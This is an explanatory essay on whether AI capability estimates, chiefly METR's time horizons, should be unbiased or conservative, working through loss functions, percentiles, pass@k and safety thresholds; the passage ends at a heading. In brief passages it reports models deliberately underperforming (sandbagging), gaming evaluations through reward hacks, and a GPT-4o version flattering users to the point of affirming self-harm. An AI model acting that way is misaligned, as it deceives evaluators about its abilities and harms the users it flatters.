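# Conservative and unbiased estimates of AI capability: which one a decision needs when errors have unequal costs

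## How AI capabilities are measured and what the measurements are used for

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, researchers use them to compare models, and forecasters use the results to project what AI will be able to do in a year or two. Every result is an estimate with some error, and overestimates and underestimates rarely do equal harm. A company that underestimates its model's ability to break into computers may release something dangerous, while one that overestimates it may withhold something useful. It therefore matters whether an estimate is unbiased, meaning that the method behind it is not systematically too high or too low, or conservative, meaning that someone chose it to err in the less harmful direction.

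### Tasks, attempts and scores

An evaluation needs tasks, one or more attempts at each, and a rule for scoring the attempts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example from cybersecurity. Testers give a model code with a security flaw that reveals a hidden piece of information when exploited. The model passes if it submits that information, so a computer can score the attempts without human judgment.

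A pass is harder to interpret. If the model saw the task in its training data, it may write out the solution from memory. The testers then learn something about its ability to exploit a flaw but nothing about its ability to find one. Even if they keep the task out of the training data, the model may look the flaw up online. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but the test then no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers have the internet. Probably no single setup avoids all these problems, so the testers have to decide which ability they want to measure and choose the conditions to fit.

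Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through better prompts, tools, extra attempts and sometimes further training. A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a software project, it needs a scaffold, a surrounding program that gives it tools, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it on a separate, larger test set, because tuning the setup on the test tasks would overstate the model's ability.

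A low score is hard to interpret when elicitation is poor. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists two ways a capable model can score badly: it may refuse certain questions, or it may deliberately underperform ("sandbagging"). Scores can also be too high. METR's staff search for "reward hacks", runs in which the model got the points without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers re-score them. A score therefore depends on the tasks and the amount of elicitation as well as the model, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

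### The 50% time horizon

Most scores are percentages on a particular test and mean little to anyone who has not seen it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a unit that outsiders can understand, human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the testers predict the model will succeed half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes.

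METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities that vary by multiples. The suite has 228 tasks, with about four human attempts at a typical one, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

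Then the model tries. METR launches six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. This gives a table of successes and failures against human times, and METR fits a curve to it. Write *p* for the chance of success and *t* for the human time in minutes. The curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more able model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to zero gives log₂ *t* = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With the made-up values α = 3 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same model would succeed about 38% of the time on tasks twice as long, and 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

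That last figure is a reason for caution for anyone who wants reliable work from a model. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, though readers often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

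The people METR timed were new to each task, like new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would have been faster. Unlike most paid work, the tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. An eight-hour horizon is therefore very different from eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

### Estimates, intervals and thresholds

A point estimate is a single best figure. A confidence interval is a range around it that shows how far off the figure could be because the data are limited. If the assumptions hold, a method that produces 95% intervals will contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

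Conservative and unbiased estimates of the same capability can differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The point estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little under half the point estimate, while the upper end is more than five times as high. The interval is lopsided because the test suite had too few hard tasks. It had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to find the limit of its ability, and METR (2026) conceded that relatively few such tasks were left in the enlarged suite it had released in January.

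METR later added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks have not removed the difficulty. In METR's own account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

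A confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks and runs were sampled, but not for an error that affects all the data. METR's original analysis also treats the human time for each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, dropped that assumption, and the intervals widened by only 14%. But if the timed people were all faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals ordinarily differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's remark about people who start a task without prior context implies a correction in the opposite direction, because the human times, and therefore the horizons, are too long for an expert who knows the project.

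Many decisions require knowing only whether a system's capability is above or below a threshold. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer has to add safeguards before going further. Gekker and colleagues consider an official who worries that software developers employed at a power plant or waterworks could use an AI system to attack it from within. One possible threshold is the ability to write malicious code that spreads between machines on the internal network and has a high chance of evading standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want experts to define such a threshold before the test, precisely enough to leave little room for dispute afterwards.

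A wide interval can be a problem when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a company had set a threshold at a 50% time horizon of 20 hours (an invented figure). Opus 4.6's point estimate of 12 hours is well below the threshold, but the upper end of its interval is far above it.

### Three uses

A company deciding on safeguards is in this position. Several large developers have published safety frameworks that tie capability thresholds to required safeguards, and they test new models against these thresholds before release. They usually rely on several kinds of evidence. In November 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model (METR, 2026). METR judged the model substantially more capable than an earlier one on tasks whose results a program can check, based mainly on one demanding task and reports from Anthropic's staff. METR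 said it was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

If the company's estimate is too low, it may release a dangerous model without the protection it needs, and the people harmed will mostly be outsiders. If the estimate is too high, the company imposes unnecessary restrictions and users lose benefits. Gekker and colleagues add that overestimates can also do harm more slowly, because people who have seen an evaluation produce false alarms may stop trusting it and then disregard it when the danger is real. This is a good reason not to treat overestimates as harmless, but it hardly makes the two errors equally serious.

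A scientist who compares models needs the difference between their scores more than the scores themselves, for example to learn whether a new training method helped or whether a model is better than last year's. If the estimate for the new model is too high, it suggests an advance that never happened, and other researchers may spend months building on it. If it is too low, a method that works may be abandoned. Neither mistake is obviously worse. An error that affects both models equally does little damage to the comparison, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for every model and comparing models at similar stages of development. Careful elicitation for one model and careless elicitation for the other would ruin the comparison even if each score accurately recorded what happened.

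Even a fair comparison can mislead if the scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. A ranking is also weak evidence of whether the top model is good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index combining many benchmarks. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

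Forecasters have been wrong in both directions within the past year. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought that more than 100 hours was likely, if it could still be measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the error runs the other way. It compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Cotra's revised forecast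 and Naam's criticism can both be right, because Cotra was forecasting performance on METR's kind of task and Naam is writing about messier work.

If a forecast is too low, governments and firms write rules and build defences too late. If it is too high, they spend money and political effort on systems that do not arrive when expected, and the next warning becomes easier to dismiss. Which error does more harm depends on who is planning and for what.

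An error that changes every horizon on the chart by the same factor matters less to forecasters, because the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At one doubling every six months, roughly the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the arrival of any given level by only about seven months. An error in the newest estimate alone is a bigger problem because it changes the slope at the end of the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts recent growth at tenfold a year, reports a friend's suspicion that measurement noise had inflated the latest figures.

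The same factor of 2.3 would raise the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to nearly 28, above the company's 20-hour threshold. Yet the company, the scientist and the forecaster usually take their figure from the same published chart, which raises the question of whether one number can serve all three.

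## What "unbiased" and "conservative" mean

Statisticians use "unbiased" in several ways. The most common sense is mean-unbiased, which means that if testers repeated an evaluation many times, their estimates would average out to the true value. A method is median-unbiased if its estimates would be too high as often as too low. Birnbaum (1964), in *Median-Unbiased Estimators*, requires either condition to hold for every possible true value. Otherwise, a method that always gave 12 hours would count as unbiased whenever a model's horizon was 12 hours.

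### Averages, medians and calibration

Suppose a model's true 50% time horizon is 12 hours, and a method returns 6, 12 or 24 hours with equal probability. The method is median-unbiased because its estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Its estimates average 14 hours, so it is biased upwards when measured in hours. On a logarithmic scale, 6, 12 and 24 are evenly spaced, so the average is exactly right. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, while most readers think in hours, so a claim that a horizon estimate is mean-unbiased needs to state the scale. Brown (1947), in *On Small-Sample Estimation*, looked for kinds of unbiasedness that still hold after a change of scale. Median-unbiasedness does, as Birnbaum points out, because converting hours to logarithms leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

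Birnbaum traces the mean kind of unbiasedness to seventeenth-century disputes about fair prices. A merchant who valued goods too high one day and too low the next treated both sides fairly in the long run if the errors cancelled out. Galileo objected that an astronomer's errors in the two directions may not be comparable. Errors about dangerous capabilities are more like the astronomer's, because restricting a harmless model last year does not help the people an underestimated model harms this year.

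An unbiased estimate may also be inaccurate. Evans's (2026) lecture notes, *Theory of Statistical Inference*, give an example in which shrinking an unbiased estimate brings it closer to the truth on average. By his formulas, shrinking the estimate reduces the mean squared error by 28% when there are four observations.

Forecasters usually want to be calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a forecaster gives a 95th percentile for each of a hundred models, about 95 of the true values should fall below their percentiles. Point estimates can be calibrated too. Among all the models with an estimated success rate of 60%, the true rates should average 60%. Mean-unbiasedness is a different condition, because it averages over the estimates that a single model might get and requires that average to equal the model's true rate.

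Suppose half of all models can do 40% of the tasks in a test and the other half can do 60%, and luck moves each score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. The raw score is unbiased, because a 60% model scores 50 or 70, which averages 60. But every model that scores 70 is a 60% model, so an evaluator who knows how ability is distributed should report 60 for a score of 70, 50 for 50 and 40 for 30. Those reports are calibrated but biased, because a 60% model now gets 50 or 60, which averages 55. Bickel and Blackwell proved in *A Note on Bayes Estimates* that, under weak conditions, an estimate that makes the best use of prior knowledge cannot also be unbiased unless it never errs. An evaluator who publishes raw scores and a forecaster who adjusts them may therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

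### Unbiased relative to a loss function

In 1951 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a definition that covers both the mean and the median. It begins with a loss function, a rule that gives the cost of each possible error. Write L(θ, *d*) for the cost of estimating *d* when the true value is θ. Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, call an estimator δ unbiased with respect to L if, for every true value θ and every other value θ′,

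E L(θ′, δ) ≥ E L(θ, δ)

where E is the average over repetitions of the test. In words, the estimates come closer on average to the true value than to any false one, and the loss function determines what "closer" means.

If the loss is the squared error, the definition gives mean-unbiasedness, because the average squared distance between the estimates and a fixed number is smallest when that number is their mean. The true value therefore has to be the mean of the estimates. If the loss is the absolute error, the same reasoning gives median-unbiasedness, where the true value has to be the median of the estimates.

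If each hour of underestimation costs 19 times as much as an hour of overestimation, an estimator is unbiased in Lehmann's sense when it is too high 95% of the time, because 19 times a 5% chance balances a 95% chance. Such a deliberately high figure is an upper-bound estimate, and its producer could truthfully call it unbiased. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) uses the term "quantile-unbiased" for any estimator with a fixed probability of falling on one side of the truth. Median-unbiased estimators are the 50% case, and Birnbaum had already noted that a median-unbiased estimate is formally an upper confidence limit at the 50% level.

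*Asymmetric Unbiased Estimation in Location Families* (1995) shows that, under a particular asymmetric loss, the best estimators that are unbiased for that loss do better than the best ordinary unbiased ones. A result in *Why the variance?* (1998) implies that mean-unbiasedness fits Lehmann's definition in general only when the loss is quadratic. An evaluator who presents a mean-unbiased estimate as the neutral choice is in effect assuming that overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally harmful.

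Lehmann's condition is still a weak one. Lehmann and Romano apply it to a choice between two actions. This resembles a safety gate, where a developer may release a model or develop it further only if its capability is low enough or its safeguards are strong enough. Suppose that passing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. An unbiased gate then has to stop dangerous models at least 95% of the time and harmless ones at most 95% of the time. A gate that stopped harmless models 94% of the time would qualify, though few developers would accept it.

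"Unbiased" can describe a central figure or a very high one, so it helps to say which is meant. Even specialists use the term loosely. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) calls upper bounds "median unbiased" if they have at least a 50% probability of being at or above the truth, and acknowledges that "not-downward biased" would be more precise.

### Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

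"Conservative" is even more confusing, because people use it for estimates that err in opposite directions. A scientist is conservative when she claims no more than she has shown. If a model has solved a ten-hour task, she reports that and makes no claim about longer ones, so her figure is a lower bound on the model's capability. A bridge engineer is conservative when he assumes the heaviest plausible load. For a dangerous capability, the scientist's approach gives a low estimate and the engineer's gives a high one.

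The scientist's meaning of "conservative" appears even in writing about safety. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists AI safety research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at a conference in Singapore. Its 2026 edition describes most AI risk evaluations as "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks". The reasoning is sound, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. The edition cites OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. But an engineer who read only "conservatively biased" in a summary would probably conclude that the evaluations overestimate the risk.

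The same edition describes attempts to reduce this bias. Some researchers test versions of a model that do not refuse requests, give the model tools, or slightly alter its internal workings, all of which tend to raise the measured capability. These methods make the evaluation more conservative in the engineer's sense but less conservative in the edition's sense.

The cautious direction also depends on whether someone fears a capability or relies on it. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 100 scans that show cancer, and the model finds 90 of the cancers. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 82% to 95%. If the hospital overestimates the model, doctors may stop checking scans that they should check, so the cautious figure is 82%. If the task were instead to find 100 security flaws in software, and the model found 90, the interval would be the same. To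 be conservative, a company that relies on the model to check its own code should plan for 82%, while an official who worries about attackers using the same model should plan for 95%.

A single release decision can require a high estimate of one thing and a low estimate of another. A cautious developer with a dangerous model and a filter that blocks misuse would assume that the model is more capable than it appears and that the filter is less effective.

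### Four ways of erring high

Even when everyone agrees that caution means erring toward higher capability, it can be applied at several points. Suppose the imaginary company with the 20-hour threshold is testing Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimate of 12 hours and an interval that reaches up to 66 hours.

The company could choose a more cautious target quantity, meaning exactly what it estimates, including who uses the model, with what tools and in how many attempts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, with the best elicitation and enough resources, and its propensities as what it tends to do in realistic use. Measuring capabilities will usually give a higher number than measuring typical use. The required success rate matters as well. On METR's curve, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes has a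 20% horizon of more than seven hours. A company that fears rare successes might reasonably care about the 20% horizon, and can try to estimate it without bias.

The company could instead keep the target quantity and report a high percentile. It would then compare 66 hours, rather than 12, with the threshold, and add safeguards.

A safety buffer lowers the level that triggers action without changing the estimate. If the company thinks 20 hours is dangerous, it might act at 10, so the 12-hour estimate would trigger action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Anthropic for not giving numbers for most of its capability thresholds. One of these was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and it is hard to say what level of ability would be safely below that. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* proposes research on more precise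 measurement partly to reduce the need for large safety margins.

The most demanding option is to require proof of inability. The company would have to add safeguards unless it could show that the model was unable to do the dangerous thing, so missing evidence would count against release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing arguments that a system is safe, includes an example claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. The example supports this claim with evidence that safety training makes the model refuse forbidden instructions in the scenarios that testers tried. This evidence falls well short of the claim because a model that refuses may still have the ability, and someone who retrains it may be able to remove the refusals.

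All four could lead the company to add safeguards to Opus 4.6, but different evidence would change its decision in each case. More hard tasks in the test suite would probably narrow the interval and lower the high percentile, but an estimate that stayed at 12 hours would still exceed a 10-hour trigger. Evidence that attackers lack the skill or money for heavy elicitation would be a reason to estimate capability under lighter elicitation instead. A company that required proof of inability would be satisfied only if the evidence together made a convincing case that the model could not do the work. If a company says only that its approach is conservative, outsiders can't tell which evidence would matter.

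### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the standard name, pass@*k*, for the probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts.

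The 20% figure is the chance of success in one attempt, and the 89% figure is the chance of at least one success in ten, so they are not unbiased and conservative estimates of the same quantity. The 20% figure applies to someone who asks the model once and has to use the answer. The 89% figure applies to an attacker who can try ten times and see which attempt worked, provided that failures have no consequences for him. If the first failure sets off an alarm that stops him, his chance of success is 20%. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* describes a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that standard, the model arguably has the capability with ten attempts but not with one.

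Testers can estimate both without bias. For one attempt, they divide the number of successes by the number of runs. For ten, *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in their paper on Codex, an OpenAI coding model. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With 4 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 10, it comes to 96%.

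The formula is less accurate here than the shortcut of putting 4/20 into the first calculation, which gives exactly the right answer of 89%. The shortcut is right only because the testers happened to see the expected number of successes. If they repeated the whole exercise many times, the formula would average 89% and the shortcut about 83%. Unbiasedness describes a method's average result over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that any one estimate is close.

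Besides choosing a conservative target quantity, the testers could use the top of the confidence interval as their estimate. With 4 successes in 20 runs, the top of the 95% interval for a single attempt is about 44%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is more than 99%.

The ten-attempt figure is harder to estimate when the 20% is an average over many tasks. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the rest also succeeds in 20% of single attempts, but its ten-attempt figure is still 20% because extra attempts do not help it. The average alone narrows the ten-attempt figure only to between 20% and 89%.

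GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours were partly of this kind. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its single-attempt rate is 50%. Someone who treated all the tasks as equally hard would calculate a ten-attempt rate of 99.9%, but the correct figure would be 67%. The 99.9% is a mistake rather than a conservative estimate, even for a safety team that prefers to err high, because nobody chose it by weighing the costs of error. For an employer who relied on GPT-5 to do the work, an overestimate would be the harmful kind of error.

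The 67% may be wrong too. A model with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six of METR's runs more than half the time. If GPT-5 had that chance on every task it failed in all six runs, ten attempts would solve about 65% of those tasks, and the ten-attempt figure would rise from 67% to 88%. The single-attempt rate would rise by only about three points. So the ten-attempt figure depends heavily on tasks where six runs are too few to estimate the success rate well.

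No analysis of the same six runs can give an estimate that is unbiased at every possible success rate. Evans shows that with *n* attempts, only polynomials in the success rate of degree *n* or less have a mean-unbiased estimator. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is a polynomial of degree ten, so testers need at least ten runs per task. With fewer, they have to make an assumption, cautious or not, about the tasks they never saw the model solve. Even ten runs would not be enough for an attacker who learns from each failure, because his attempts are not independent and the formula does not apply.

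### The top of an interval is not a maximum

*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), a paper on statistical inference, treats the two ends of a confidence interval as estimates with a chosen probability of being too high. For the top of a 95% interval with equal tails, that probability is 97.5%, so a model's true capability may still be higher. If METR measured forty models this way and all its assumptions held, it should expect about one of them to have a true horizon above the top of its interval.

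An interval also applies only to the target quantity the testers measured. The model with 4 successes in 20 runs had an interval that ended at 44%, yet with ten attempts it succeeds 89% of the time. Better tools or further training could also raise its single-attempt rate above 44%, and more runs with the old setup would not reveal that. Whether any amount of testing could establish a true maximum is a separate and harder question.

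The error is easiest to make when a model fails every attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that the estimated standard error is then zero, even though the true success rate may be higher than zero. An interval calculated from that standard error would begin and end at 0%. Yet a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail every attempt in about one of every eight 20-attempt tests.

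## How the costs of error determine the best estimate

An evaluator who has tested a model has to turn the results into a numerical estimate of its capability. To find the best estimate, she needs a loss function, which gives the cost of each possible error, and a probability for every value the capability might have. For each estimate, she multiplies the cost of each possible error by its probability and adds up the products to get the expected cost. The best estimate is the one with the lowest expected cost.

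Suppose her median estimate of the model's 50% time horizon is 8 hours, and she gives a 95% chance that it lies between 2 and 32 hours. Suppose also that her belief is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal distribution. Her interval runs from a quarter of the median to four times the median, so its ends are equally far from the median on a logarithmic scale. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ = ln 4 / 1.96, or about 0.71.

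### Squared, absolute and percentage errors

Write *H* for the true horizon and *d* for her estimate. If an error costs its own square, the expected cost splits into two parts:

E(*H* − *d*)² = Var(*H*) + (E *H* − *d*)²

The variance, Var(*H*), reflects how uncertain she is, and her choice of *d* cannot change it. The other part falls to zero when *d* equals E *H*, the mean of her belief, so the mean is the best estimate under squared loss. The mean of a lognormal belief is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about 10.3 hours here. It is higher than the median because the horizon can be further above the median than below it. For example, a horizon of 32 hours is 24 hours above the median, while one of 2 hours is only 6 hours below it.

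Now let the cost be proportional to the size of the error, and suppose she raises her estimate by one minute. The error shrinks by a minute if the true horizon is above the estimate and grows by a minute if it is below. Raising the estimate therefore lowers the expected cost as long as the truth is more likely to be above it than below, so her best estimate is the median, 8 hours.

The mean also depends on the unit. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, so on a scale of doublings her belief is a bell curve with its mean and median at 3. An evaluator who minimises squared error in doublings therefore reports 8 hours, while one who holds the same belief but minimises squared error in hours reports 10.3 hours. The median is 8 hours on both scales. Nobody has settled which scale is natural for time horizons, and the uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks is a reason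 to doubt both.

Percentage error, a common way of scoring forecasts, favours low estimates. It divides the size of the error by the true value, and between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three surveys of businesses and organisations cited in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009). If the evaluator estimates 8 hours, her error is 300% when the true value is 2 hours but only 75% when it is 32. To minimise her expected percentage error, she should report about 4.9 hours, well below her median. Choosing an evaluation method by its average percentage error would therefore favour underestimates, which is the wrong direction to err for a dangerous capability.

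Gneiting shows that a mismatched scoring rule can rank less informed forecasters above a better informed one. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A statistician who knew the process that generated the values forecast the true mean each day, while an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, and the optimist beat her when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. She lost because forecasting the mean doesn't minimize either kind of error. When a forecaster with the same knowledge fitted his forecasts to each rule, he beat both the optimist and the pessimist every time. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either announce the scoring rule beforehand or name the feature they want, such as the mean or a particular percentile.

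### The percentile rule

So far, an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size have been equally bad for a given true value. *Asymmetric loss functions*, a chapter of teaching notes on statistics, illustrates unequal costs with a host who does not know how many guests will come. Most hosts order extra cake, because five uneaten slices are better than five guests without cake.

Let each hour of underestimate cost *a* and each hour of overestimate cost *b*. If the evaluator raises her estimate slightly, she saves *a* per hour when the truth is higher and loses *b* per hour when it is lower. Raising it pays as long as

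*a* × P(*H* > *d*) > *b* × P(*H* < *d*)

She should stop where the two sides are equal. If F(*d*) is the probability that the horizon is no higher than *d*, this happens where *a*(1 − F(*d*)) = *b*F(*d*), or

F(*d*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The best estimate is therefore the *a*/(*a* + *b*) percentile of her belief. When the costs are equal, this is again the median. If underestimates cost 9 times as much as overestimates, she should report the 90th percentile, about 19.8 hours. If they cost 99 times as much, she should report the 99th percentile, about 41 hours. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) point out in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* that this rule works for a belief of any shape, not only a bell curve.

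Reporting the wrong percentile raises the expected cost of error. Let the cost of overestimating by one hour be the unit. If underestimating by an hour costs 9 times as much, an estimate of 8 hours has an expected cost of about 36, and an estimate of 19.8 hours has an expected cost of about 19. If the two errors cost the same, the expected cost is about 5 for the 8-hour estimate and about 11 for the 19.8-hour estimate. The expected cost therefore roughly doubles if a forecaster with equal costs uses a safety team's estimate of 19.8 hours, or if the safety team uses the forecaster's estimate of 8 hours.

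Like the median, any other percentile is the same horizon whether it is calculated in hours or in doublings. Gneiting shows more generally that the same percentile remains best if costs are proportional to distance on any increasing scale. A company whose costs are 9 to 1 per hour and a company whose costs are 9 to 1 per doubling should therefore both report 19.8 hours if they share the evaluator's belief, even though their costs differ. If the estimate is 8 hours and costs are 9 to 1 per hour, a true horizon of 16 hours costs 72 and a true horizon of 4 hours costs 4. Underestimating by a factor of two is then 18 times as costly as overestimating by the same factor, compared with 9 times when costs are 9 to 1 per doubling. *Loss Functions*, an encyclopedia entry, reports a similar warning from the economist Clive Granger, who thought it implausible to use the same loss function for a quantity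 and for its logarithm.

### When costs grow exponentially

Costs may also rise faster than the size of the error. A company that underestimates a model by a factor of four may have missed a kind of attack that a model half as able could not carry out. Economists often describe such costs with the LINEX loss, which Hal Varian introduced in the 1970s in work on assessing property values. It grows almost linearly on one side and almost exponentially on the other. For a true value *y* and an estimate *d*, a version that punishes underestimates is

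L = *c* (e^(*k*(*y* − *d*)) − *k*(*y* − *d*) − 1)

where *c* sets the units and a larger positive *k* makes the loss more lopsided. When the estimate is too low, *y* − *d* is positive and the exponential term takes over. When the estimate is too high, that term shrinks towards zero and the linear term remains.

To find the best estimate, take the expected loss and set its derivative with respect to *d* to zero. This gives e^(*kd*) = E e^(*ky*), and therefore

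*d* = (1/*k*) ln E e^(*ky*)

Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, gives this solution with the signs reversed, because his version punishes overestimates. If the belief about *y* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(*ky*) is e^(*k*μ + *k*²σ²/2), and the solution becomes

*d* = μ + *k*σ²/2

The evaluator cannot apply this to her horizon in hours. Her belief about the hours is lognormal, so an exponential cost grows faster than the probabilities fall, and every estimate has the same infinite expected cost. She can apply it to the logarithm of the horizon, where her belief is normal, and the best estimate in hours is then 8 × e^(*k*σ²/2).

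With *k* = 4, the loss from underestimating by a factor of two is about 7 times the loss from overestimating by the same factor, and for a factor of four the ratio is about 55. The best estimate is then 21.8 hours. With *k* = 1 it is 10.3 hours, which is exactly the mean that squared loss gave, so someone who sees only that estimate can't tell which loss function produced it.

The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the evaluator is. Suppose further testing leaves her median at 8 hours but narrows the 95% interval to between 4 and 16 hours.

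| Cost of an error | Best estimate, interval 2 to 32 hours | Best estimate, interval 4 to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage error | 4.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Absolute error | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Squared error in hours | 10.3 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Underestimates cost 9 times as much | 19.8 hours | 12.6 hours |
| LINEX on log-hours, *k* = 4 | 21.8 hours | 10.3 hours |
| Underestimates cost 99 times as much | 41 hours | 18 hours |

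The LINEX estimate falls especially fast because its correction depends on the variance, which drops to a quarter when the standard deviation halves. A fixed rule, such as always multiplying the median by two and a half, would not adjust for changes in uncertainty. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, suggested adding a constant to the forecast as a useful though imperfect way to allow for unequal costs. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when uncertainty varies, the best correction varies with it. In periods of very low uncertainty, a constant correction suited to average conditions can do worse than no correction.

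Uncertainty about time horizons does vary, and when better measurement reduces it, the same costs of error call for less caution. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the point estimate on the old task suite and 2.3 times on a larger one. If the upper half of each interval is treated as lognormal, an evaluator for whom underestimates are nine times as costly as overestimates should have multiplied the point estimate by about 2.6 with the old suite and about 1.7 with the larger one.

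### A yes-or-no gate

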